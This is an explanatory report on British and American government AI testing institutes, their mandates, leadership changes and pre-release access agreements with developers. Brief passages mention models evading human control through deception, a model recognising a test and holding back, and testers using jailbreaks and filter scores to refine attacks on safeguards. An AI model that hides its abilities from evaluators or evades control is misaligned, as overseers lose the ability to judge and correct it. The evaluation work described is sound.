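# Government AI testing institutes and their access to models before release

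## What government AI testing institutes are and why they were set up

A government AI testing institute is a public body that tests the most capable AI models, often before release, and reports the results to ministers, to the companies that built the models and sometimes to the public. By far the best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains, and the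 centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though this report calls it CAISI. Both institutes test models by agreement with the companies and cannot order a company to hand one over.

### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term is contested, as the UK government acknowledged in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The government used it to mean "the cutting edge" and allowed AISI to examine narrower systems too if they could do serious harm.

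President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) attempted a more exact definition. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and a high level of performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evading human control through deception. Because nobody can apply this definition without testing the model first, the order's reporting rules relied on the amount of computation used in training, which a company can calculate in advance. Until officials could write something better, the rules covered any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for a model trained mainly on biological sequences.

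Developers build these models in stages. The longest is training on a very large body of text, code and images, which produces most of the model's abilities. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The developer then tests successive versions, adds filters and monitoring, and decides whether and how to release the model. It may release the model as a service that people use through an app, or as a file that anyone can download.

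An outside tester can examine a model at several stages. Testing it before the developer adds protections shows what the underlying model can do. Testing a near-final version shows whether the protections hold, though the developer may then have little time left to change anything. Testing can also continue after release. CAISI does some of each. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased, and developers frequently gave it versions with the protections reduced or removed.

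Part of this work is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, for example, let it examine their models at this stage.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, an evaluator might give the model a program with a known security flaw and see whether it finds the flaw and writes a working attack. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as refusal training or a filter that blocks questions about culturing a pathogen. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and a user who gets round the refusal can use that ability. Biden's order accounted for this by counting a model as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards.

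Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. The same model may fail a hacking problem when an evaluator types in a single question, but solve it when given a command line, a day to work and a hundred attempts. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In 2023 the UK government called this error the "evaluation-capability gap" and listed closing it as a possible research project for the new institute.

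An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The download does not include the developer's filters, users can train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall it. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for one behind a company's own service, where the developer can still add protections later. Open models also limit how long safeguards on closed models can keep a dangerous ability out of reach. When the AI Security Institute compared the cyber abilities of open and closed models, it found that GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the current gap holds, an institute that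 finds a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model has roughly half a year before a model with a similar ability is free to download.

### Why governments wanted testers of their own

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a small team inside the science department, said in its first progress report in September 2023 that AI companies were marking their own homework, and argued for a neutral third party. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), used the same phrase in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* in October, when he announced the institute. A company racing its rivals has a reason to find its own model safe enough to release. The government added that developers' tests followed no common standard of quality, and that nobody outside the companies could verify the results.

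All this is a good argument for an outside tester, but a weaker one for a government tester. Sunak was not quite right when he told his audience that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. A non-profit called ARC Evals had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing their systems before release, and Sunak's own Taskforce had announced it as a partner seven weeks before the speech. Governments also have an interest in how the industry fares. Sunak promised in the same speech that leading on safety would draw AI jobs to Britain. A state tester has an advantage over the developer because it has no revenue that depends on a particular release, but a charity has that advantage too.

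Secrecy is a stronger argument for government testing. An evaluator has to know which details matter to judge whether a model gives real help towards a nuclear or biological weapon, and states keep those details classified. The UK government concluded that only governments could run such tests. The Taskforce had chosen its advisory board with this in mind, appointing the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser alongside AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. But the argument applies to only part of the work, because AISI's founding list of things to test also included biased outputs and psychological harm, which evaluators can study without security clearance.

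Another reason was that the government knew little about frontier AI. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived as the Taskforce's chair in June 2023, a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, who had three years' experience. Sunak did not want to rush into regulation, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He set up a testing body to learn about AI first. The government gave AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and described its evaluations as an early warning system.

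*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, sent on 29 November 2026 by AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed Burnham on the growing risks. The directors reported that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could outpace the ability to oversee and control them. The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee, and the MP Liam Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham also called for international agreement on guardrails that day. The letter didn't settle whether the directors are right, but it gave the prime minister a warning from the government's own staff, which he could not have had in early 2023.

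### The taskforce, Bletchley and the first institutes

Rishi Sunak's government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million. It was modelled on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce and had the same freedom to move quickly, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Eleven weeks after he started as its leader, Hogarth said his researchers had more than fifty years of combined experience in frontier AI. By then, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised access to their models.

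On 1 and 2 November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The testing commitments came on the second day, in a statement the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). Ten countries and the European Union took part: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. So did Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Sunak had invited China to the summit, but the testing statement does not list it.

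The participants agreed that new models should be assessed for dangerous capabilities before and after deployment, and that developers have a responsibility to test their own systems. Governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models developed within their countries. They planned to invest in public testing capacity, work towards shared methods and, where safe, share results with other countries where a model would be used.

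The UK government later summarised this as an agreement to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. That summary is generous, because the statement's main verbs are "recognise" and "plan", and no company undertook to give any government a particular model by a particular date. The emphasis on models developed at home was also awkward for the UK as host, since most of the companies present were American. Another clause preserved governments' right to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries, but gave them no means of getting access to those models before release. Still, ten major AI companies had publicly accepted at the summit that they should no longer be the only judges of their models' safety.

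Britain launched AISI the same day, turning the Taskforce into a permanent body. Its initial functions were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

The American institute began somewhat differently, with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. The order directed NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to find a system's flaws, often by attacking it. It also directed the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether models could generate nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of the largest models report the results of their own red-team tests to the government. The reporting requirement was legally binding under the Defense Production Act, but it did not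 oblige companies to let officials test the models themselves. It lapsed as policy when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the week Biden signed the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced a new body within NIST to carry out the department's share of the work. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director, and in August 2024 the institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI.

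Japan opened its own institute in February 2024. Canada and South Korea followed that November, when the existing bodies first met as an international network. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts organisations resembling AISI in ten other countries, many of which had British help.

### Tester, standards writer, regulator, intelligence agency

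People often expect these institutes to do things they have no power to do, mostly because four different jobs get mixed up.

| Role | What it produces | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Findings about a particular model | Yes | Yes |
| Standards writer | Methods and specifications for others to follow | A growing part of its work | Yes, in support of NIST and industry |
| Regulator | Binding rules, permissions and penalties | No | No |
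| Intelligence agency | Secret knowledge about threats and adversaries | No | No |

The most harmful misunderstanding is that these institutes are regulators. A reader who learns that AISI tested a model before release may assume that AISI approved it, as a regulator approves a new medicine. The UK government ruled this out from the beginning. AISI is "not a regulator", its evaluations are not pass/fail tests, it does not designate any system as safe, and it is not responsible for release decisions. It also cannot compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it depends on developers' goodwill, and that in autumn 2026 it lost early access for 17 days after the White House asked companies to withhold new models from it. CAISI's remit is similarly based on voluntary agreements. Even Biden's order gave the reporting duty to the Secretary of Commerce, not to the institute.

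CAISI and AISI started with very different roles in standards, but those roles have become more similar. CAISI is part of NIST, an agency that specialises in measurement. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it develops guidelines and helps industry with voluntary standards. Its remit also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. These trade goals don't make CAISI's measurements wrong, but foreign readers of its assessments have reason to keep them in mind. The AI Security Institute (AISI) started as a research body and still defines its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks. It moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, in July 2026. According to the Prime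 Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it will now publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

The institutes are hardest to distinguish from intelligence agencies. CAISI assesses foreign adversaries' AI systems, looks for backdoors in them and tracks international competition, as an intelligence analyst might. But the methods differ, as neither CAISI nor AISI has the job of gathering secrets. NIST gives CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations and has it coordinate with the intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from elsewhere in government can take part. AISI likewise draws on the defence and security services for expertise. Both institutes need the knowledge of people who do intelligence work, because a tester without it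 may not recognise a dangerous answer from a model.

### The chain from mandate to decision

A test can affect a model only if a series of tasks goes right, each depending on the ones before it. Ministers have to give the institute a mandate that specifies which dangers it should look for and who may redirect it. The institute then has to negotiate access with developers, who can refuse. It has to recruit specialists for lower salaries than the developers pay, and find the computing power to run large models many times. It also has to build its tests in advance, because a team that starts designing them when the model arrives will probably finish after the release.

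The institute then tests the model in whatever time the developer allows. Staff with security clearance and the intelligence agencies join in when the tests concern nuclear weapons or serious cyber attacks. If a foreign developer has signed no agreement, the institute usually has to wait for the release and test what anyone can download or buy. A minister can respond to the findings by warning the public or proposing a law. Under the voluntary arrangements in both countries, the developer decides whether to strengthen the safeguards, postpone the launch or go ahead as planned.

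## Setting the mandate: what an institute is told to test, and who controls it

A government that sets up a testing institute has to decide which dangers it will test for, which department will house it, whom its director answers to, and whether to put any of this into law. Neither Britain nor the United States has passed a law establishing its institute. Britain's AISI is a directorate, an ordinary part of a government department, and the Commerce Department set up the American institute. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a 2024 Senate bill, would have given the American institute a legal basis, but it did not pass before that Congress ended.

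A government can set up an institute faster without a statute. Sunak launched AISI in autumn 2023, a week after announcing it. A law drafted then would have taken far longer and might have fixed definitions that the next generation of models made useless. But when a minister sets up an institute by announcement, another minister can change it the same way. Since 2023, without a vote in either legislature, both institutes have changed their names and their lists of risks, AISI has moved to a different department, and the White House has become involved in running CAISI.

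### Which dangers to test for

Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* named a broad range of risks from frontier AI, including misuse, loss of control and societal harms. A small institute cannot test every model for all of these, so the AI Security Institute had to choose which models to test. It spent its first year on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models. It said it expected those to give the best insight into where AI was heading. This is a sensible way to look for new abilities but a poor way to find out whether an older, cheaper program treats job applicants unfairly.

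Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, narrowed the list on 14 February 2025, when he announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Kyle's department said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

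Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and despite the new name and focus, he was mostly right. The results AISI published for five models in May 2024 already covered chemistry and biology, cyber attacks, autonomous agents and safeguards, but not bias, which was on the founding list. Loss of control stayed in scope after the renaming, and in July 2025 AISI launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Some of the societal research also continued. The institute's home page still features a large set of experiments on how chatbots persuade people, which appeared in *Science* ten months after Kyle's announcement.

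So the February change reduced AISI's actual testing less than the announcement suggested. It mainly ended the institute's public commitment to look for biased outputs. Other parts of the British state deal with some of the wider harms. The culture department is now responsible for policy on online safety and disinformation, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since announced a disinformation centre, as Stan reported in *'Rise to this moment'* (2026). But AISI is the part of government that developers give access to models before release, so British officials will probably encounter harms outside its mandate only once the public has the model.

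The American mandate changed more sharply. The institute survived Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 because the Commerce Department, rather than the order, had created it. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month. On 3 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that censorship and regulation had been used for too long "under the guise of national security", and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems.

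Lutnick's complaint is hard to connect to anything the old institute had done, since it had no power to censor a model or impose a standard. His statement makes more sense as a promise that the centre would never do either.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 turned the new remit into tasks. CAISI was to:

- evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyber attacks;
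- look for backdoors and other foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy;
- study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and publish the results;
- help build and update the government's security tests, and work with national security agencies and research institutions on them.

Under the same plan, NIST was to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general framework for managing AI risk. CAISI's remit therefore still covered the content of a model's answers when the model was Chinese, but the centre seems to have stopped reporting publicly even on that. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in August 2026 that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on manipulated content. In his letter,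 released as the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), he asked Lutnick whether the centre would test for it again.

A list of dangers also doesn't define how much danger is too much. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts the lack of definitions of acceptable harm first among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. AISI can report that a new model gives a novice more help with a pathogen than the last one did, but nobody has told it, or the developer, how much help would be unacceptable. The committee wants the government to make that decision and answer to Parliament for it. That seems right, since the scientists who measure a risk have no special authority over how much of it the public should bear. The United States has a threshold for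 cyber abilities under Executive Order 14409, but the threshold is classified.

### From testing models to recommending practice

In autumn 2026 Britain began to widen AISI's job again, in a different direction. Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that decisions about AI were too important to leave to chance. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up global principles and standards, and said he would seek agreement on them through its presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to *Burnham* in Teknisk Ukeblad, a Norwegian engineering magazine. Stan noted that Trump rejects such global rules.

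The AI Security Institute (AISI) took up its part of the work on 12 October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It said Burnham had committed to principles and standards under which companies develop the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. It warned that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks were now appearing earlier, while a model was still in development. It proposed to work with developers on better practices, which might later inform formal technical standards.

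AISI added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It had good reason to say so, because it had only just regained early access to American models after the White House's intervention, and a company that suspects its tester of drafting regulations may show it less. The disclaimer is accurate about AISI's own powers, but government buyers could still require the practices in contracts, or Parliament could write them into the legislation that the Commons committee has asked for. Developers who help AISI write best practice in 2026 presumably know that they may also be shaping the rules they face in 2028.

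This also changes what AISI examines. A tester can judge a finished model without knowing much about how the company works, but advising on controls during development requires knowing the company's internal systems, including models it may never release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to go further and help build up Britain's private testing industry by setting requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. They concede that this would exceed its remit as a security research body and would need a deliberate political decision. They also warn against stretching the technical staff, and would keep AISI out of funding research or leading the use of AI in the public sector.

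### Who gives the instructions

That last warning is relevant to AISI's move to the Cabinet Office. Burnham broke up the science department in July 2026 and moved AISI there, together with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. The Cabinet Office now leads on spreading AI through the Civil Service, while a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is supposed to use AI to increase growth. The Cabinet Office therefore has its own reasons to want the models to be good enough to use. The science department had a similar conflict because it also promoted the industry. The move does have the advantage that AISI's warnings, such as the directors' November letter, can reach the centre of government more directly.

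Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, so she helped to run the tests while advising on the policy that depended on them. There is no sign that this affected any finding. She then became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The AI minister credited her with building up the institute and establishing zones for AI investment across the country.

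CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The administration hired Collin Burns, an AI researcher, in April and dismissed him within days. Chris Fall replaced him and left after three months. The Commerce Department's spokesman told Reuters that Fall had resigned, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), whereas Khanna's letter cited public reports that the White House had ousted both men. Both accounts of Fall's departure may be true, since officials often resign when told to. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

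The White House became more involved in running the centre while its directors changed. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information, Lutnick invited two White House officials in about April to manage the centre with him: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

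The centre got its latest name, CAISSI, in the same weeks. On 29 September Trump signed the order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Morales reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that Trump thought AI's only problem was its branding. The new name puts innovation ahead of standards, but the centre's tasks are almost the same as those Lutnick set out in June 2025.

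On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Several senior officials above CAISI now have a claim on its work, and Trump has given at least one of them, Clayton, the job of coordinating the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI.

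On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its story, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two unnamed former government officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The earlier account of planned transfers came partly from a White House official, so there is little doubt about the general direction. The informality is itself a problem, because if a report disappears or a director is dismissed, Congress cannot easily tell whether to question the Commerce Secretary, the acting director or the White House.

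### A narrower job or a weaker institute

People who defend these changes can argue that they helped the American institute survive. The Biden order is gone, but the testers stayed and kept evaluating models. An institute that still had misinformation and fairness in its mandate might have been abolished too. This can't be verified, but the argument fits the American case better than the British one, because no British government had threatened to close AISI. Some defenders also told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money.

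Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's judgements on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The ABC News story gives no example of an altered result, so for now the concern is about what the new arrangement permits.

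The defenders and the critics are partly talking about different years. The 2025 renamings changed what the institutes look for, and the defenders have the better case on that change, at least for weapons and cyber attacks. The critics are more convincing about the events of 2026, which changed who controls CAISI. Readers can see a narrow remit and allow for it. Political control is worse because it can distort any of an institute's findings, including those on biological weapons, without readers of the published report being able to tell.

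Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between them:

- **What happens to bad news.** The best test is a finding that embarrasses an American company the administration favours. An inspector general or a congressional committee could compare the evaluators' draft with the version that reached ministers or the public.
- **Which tests disappear.** A list of the tests that CAISI ran on each model since 2024 would show whether it dropped only the topics that Lutnick excluded. If tests for loss of control also thinned out, a narrower remit would not explain it.
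- **Whether AISI gets the same results.** The two institutes test some of the same models. If CAISI were consistently milder about American models than AISI, after allowing for differences in method, political pressure would be a plausible reason.
- **Why the directors left.** Khanna asked the department to justify both departures by 1 September. A specific, documented reason, such as a conflict of interest, would count for the defenders.

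The centre's recent silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because officials may withhold a report to protect either secrets or a company. The choice of the next permanent director should be more informative, particularly if the administration picks someone with a technical reputation to lose and keeps them on after they report an unwelcome result.

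## Negotiating access: what voluntary agreements give the tester and what they withhold

AISI and CAISI cannot demand access to models, so each negotiates access agreements, which set the terms on which a developer lets a government body test its models. The terms matter because an institute that gets a model a month before launch, with the safeguards off, can learn things it could not learn in two days with an ordinary customer account.

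### The agreements so far

The American institute signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* presented them as the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The memoranda also provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) described them as not legally binding. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and they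 left out the other frontier developers.

CAISI filled part of that gap in May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these agreements, developers may supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. MeriTalk reported that CAISI also said it had renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The 2024 announcement is therefore an unreliable guide to what those two companies now promise. It is unclear from the announcements whether the new terms only match the narrower mandate that Lutnick set or are also easier on the companies.

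AISI's published arrangements are vaguer still about testing. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI promised access in 2023, before the institute existed, and the British government has since signed memoranda with several developers. Google DeepMind's memorandum with AISI, which the company announced in December 2025, is mainly about research. The company agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas, and to publish joint reports on subjects such as how to monitor a model's written reasoning. It did not publicly commit to handing over each new model a set number of days before launch, but in practice AISI has tested its models before release anyway.

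| Term | US agreements, August 2024 | US agreements, May 2026 | AISI and Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Major new models | Frontier models | Proprietary models, for research |
| Time before release | No public figure | No public figure | No public figure |
| Versions without safeguards | No public commitment | Developers may provide them | No public commitment |
| Testing after release | Yes | Yes | No public commitment |
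| Publication | No provision for public transparency about tests | No public terms | Joint research reports |
| Legal force | Not binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |

### Which model, which version and how early

The phrase "major new models" leaves open who decides that a model is major. If the developer decides, it can call a release an upgrade and skip the test, even if the new version can work unattended for far longer. The institute then has gaps in its record of the developer's models and may miss the version in which a dangerous ability first appeared. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing on a trigger that both can check, such as the amount of computation used in training or the score on a particular test.

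A promise of access before release also doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own use. AISI's directors told Burnham that this gap has become more serious now that companies use AI to build their next models. An institute that tests only models intended for release may learn about a new ability months after the developer's staff began relying on it.

The parties also have to choose which version of the model to test. Testing an early version gives the developer time to act on the findings, but further training may change the model so much that they no longer apply. Findings from a near-final version are more likely to apply at release but leave less time for changes. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials at a White House meeting in August 2026 encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. That makes sense for an agency that wants to know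 what attackers will soon have, but it is less useful for improving safeguards. Ideally the tester would get both versions, and notice of any substantial change afterwards. Without that notice, a developer can advertise that the government tested its model even if the government never saw the final version.

A promise of access "before release" does not guarantee enough lead time, since a developer can keep it by opening an account for the institute the evening before. Testers with too few days have to drop the slow work first, such as long hacking tasks, repeated attempts and experiments that need laboratory specialists. These tests are the most likely to reveal the model's best performance, so a short window tends to make a model look safer than it is.

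### From a customer account to the weights

The simplest kind of access is the interface that customers use, where the tester sends requests and reads the answers. This works well for checking whether safeguards hold against ordinary users but poorly for measuring ability, because a refusal can hide what the model can do.

Testing a version without safeguards largely solves the problem of refusals hiding what a model can do. Developers frequently give CAISI such versions, but the public description of the May agreements says only that they "may", which seems to leave the choice to them. An institute that doesn't get one has to spend its limited days on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round refusals. If a jailbreak fails, the institute learns little about what the model could do for a more skilful attacker.

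Seeing how safeguards work helps testers evaluate them. CAISI and AISI worked together in 2025 to test the security of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Anthropic said afterwards that it had given the testers several configurations, from unprotected to fully protected, as well as the scores that its filters assigned to their prompts. Testers who can see those scores can tell which failed attacks came close and improve them step by step. Without the scores, testers who have only a few weeks may give up on an attack that a criminal would complete if given a year.

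Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show customers only a summary. The full text can help a tester find out whether a model failed a task because a tool broke, because the model lacked the ability, or because it recognised the test and held back. This evidence is imperfect, because the written reasoning doesn't always match what produced the answer. But a tester with only the final answers will find it much harder to notice that a low score is misleading.

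The fullest access is to the model's weights, its learned parameters. An institute that held them could run the model on its own computers, retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and study its internal activity. It could also keep its test questions from the developer, which matters when they are classified. But developers have a strong reason to refuse, since anyone who stole a copy of the weights would have the whole model permanently. The public descriptions of the American agreements don't mention weights. An institute can get some of the same benefits if the developer retrains the model on request or installs it on isolated computers, but it then depends on the developer for each new experiment.

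### Secrets, publication and walking away

The institute wants to keep its test questions out of the developer's training data, because a model that has seen the questions will score well without being more capable. The developer wants to keep its architecture, training data and launch dates from competitors, and will share less if the protections for this information are weak. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies that join the government's new review process may face more probing questions about their models, and that collecting the answers in federal systems could make those systems a target for hackers.

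Overly broad confidentiality can also stop an institute from warning the agency that protects hospitals or power stations, or from comparing results with a partner institute abroad. The agreement should therefore name who in government may see which material, and for what purpose. A blanket promise of secrecy is easier to sign, but it leaves the parties to argue over these questions during an emergency.

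The right to publish matters for a similar reason. When CAISI and AISI found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, the companies described the resulting improvements in their own blog posts, as NIST acknowledged. Developers reasonably need time to repair a flaw before anyone describes it, but a fixed delay would give them that. If the developer can veto publication, the institute cannot correct a company that mentions government testing at a launch but leaves out the worst result.

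Under a non-binding memorandum, the developer can withhold its next model or stop a test halfway without breaking any law. Evaluators know this and may word a report gently because they will need the company's next model in three months. An exit clause could at least require notice and let the institute finish the current test and keep its results. The government can also reconsider an agreement, as CAISI did when it renegotiated those made in 2024.

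The informality does have one advantage. Companies have voluntarily given testers unprotected models and filter scores because they found the testers' work useful, whereas lawyers complying with a statute might hand over only what it required.

### The review window in Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 Trump created a second route to early access, with a much larger role for the security agencies. Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models, with NIST among those they had to consult. Under section 3(b), in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers would be able to:

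1. ask the government to determine whether a model under development is a covered frontier model, meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure;
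3. work with the government to select those trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can help to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public gets it. Reporters often describe the 30 days as a period before public release, as in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offers three days is still within the terms of the order.

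Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court, so a company whose secrets leaked during a review would have to rely on a contract or some other law.

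That same month, the administration also put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before making them available, according to Forlini. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers can legally decline to take part in the framework, but they know that the administration put export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

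An earlier draft, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May, allowed a longer window of up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. He rejected the draft hours before the signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said Sacks had secured both the 30 days and the voluntary design, while others pushed for a mandatory one.

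The industry had a reasonable argument against 90 days. Anthropic released two models within about a month that September, so a three-month review could last longer than a model remained the company's newest. But the cut mattered less than it might appear, because neither draft set a minimum. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, called the change "a minor win" for the industry. He thought the signed order was practically the same document, and that companies still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

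### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to write the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) cited a White House official as saying they met the deadline, and reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents. On 4 August officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House said it did not plan to publish the framework.

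Some of the contents leaked. According to Axios, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It limits employees' access to a model during the review and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part. It was unclear how the government would choose trusted partners, or whether a foreign government could be one.

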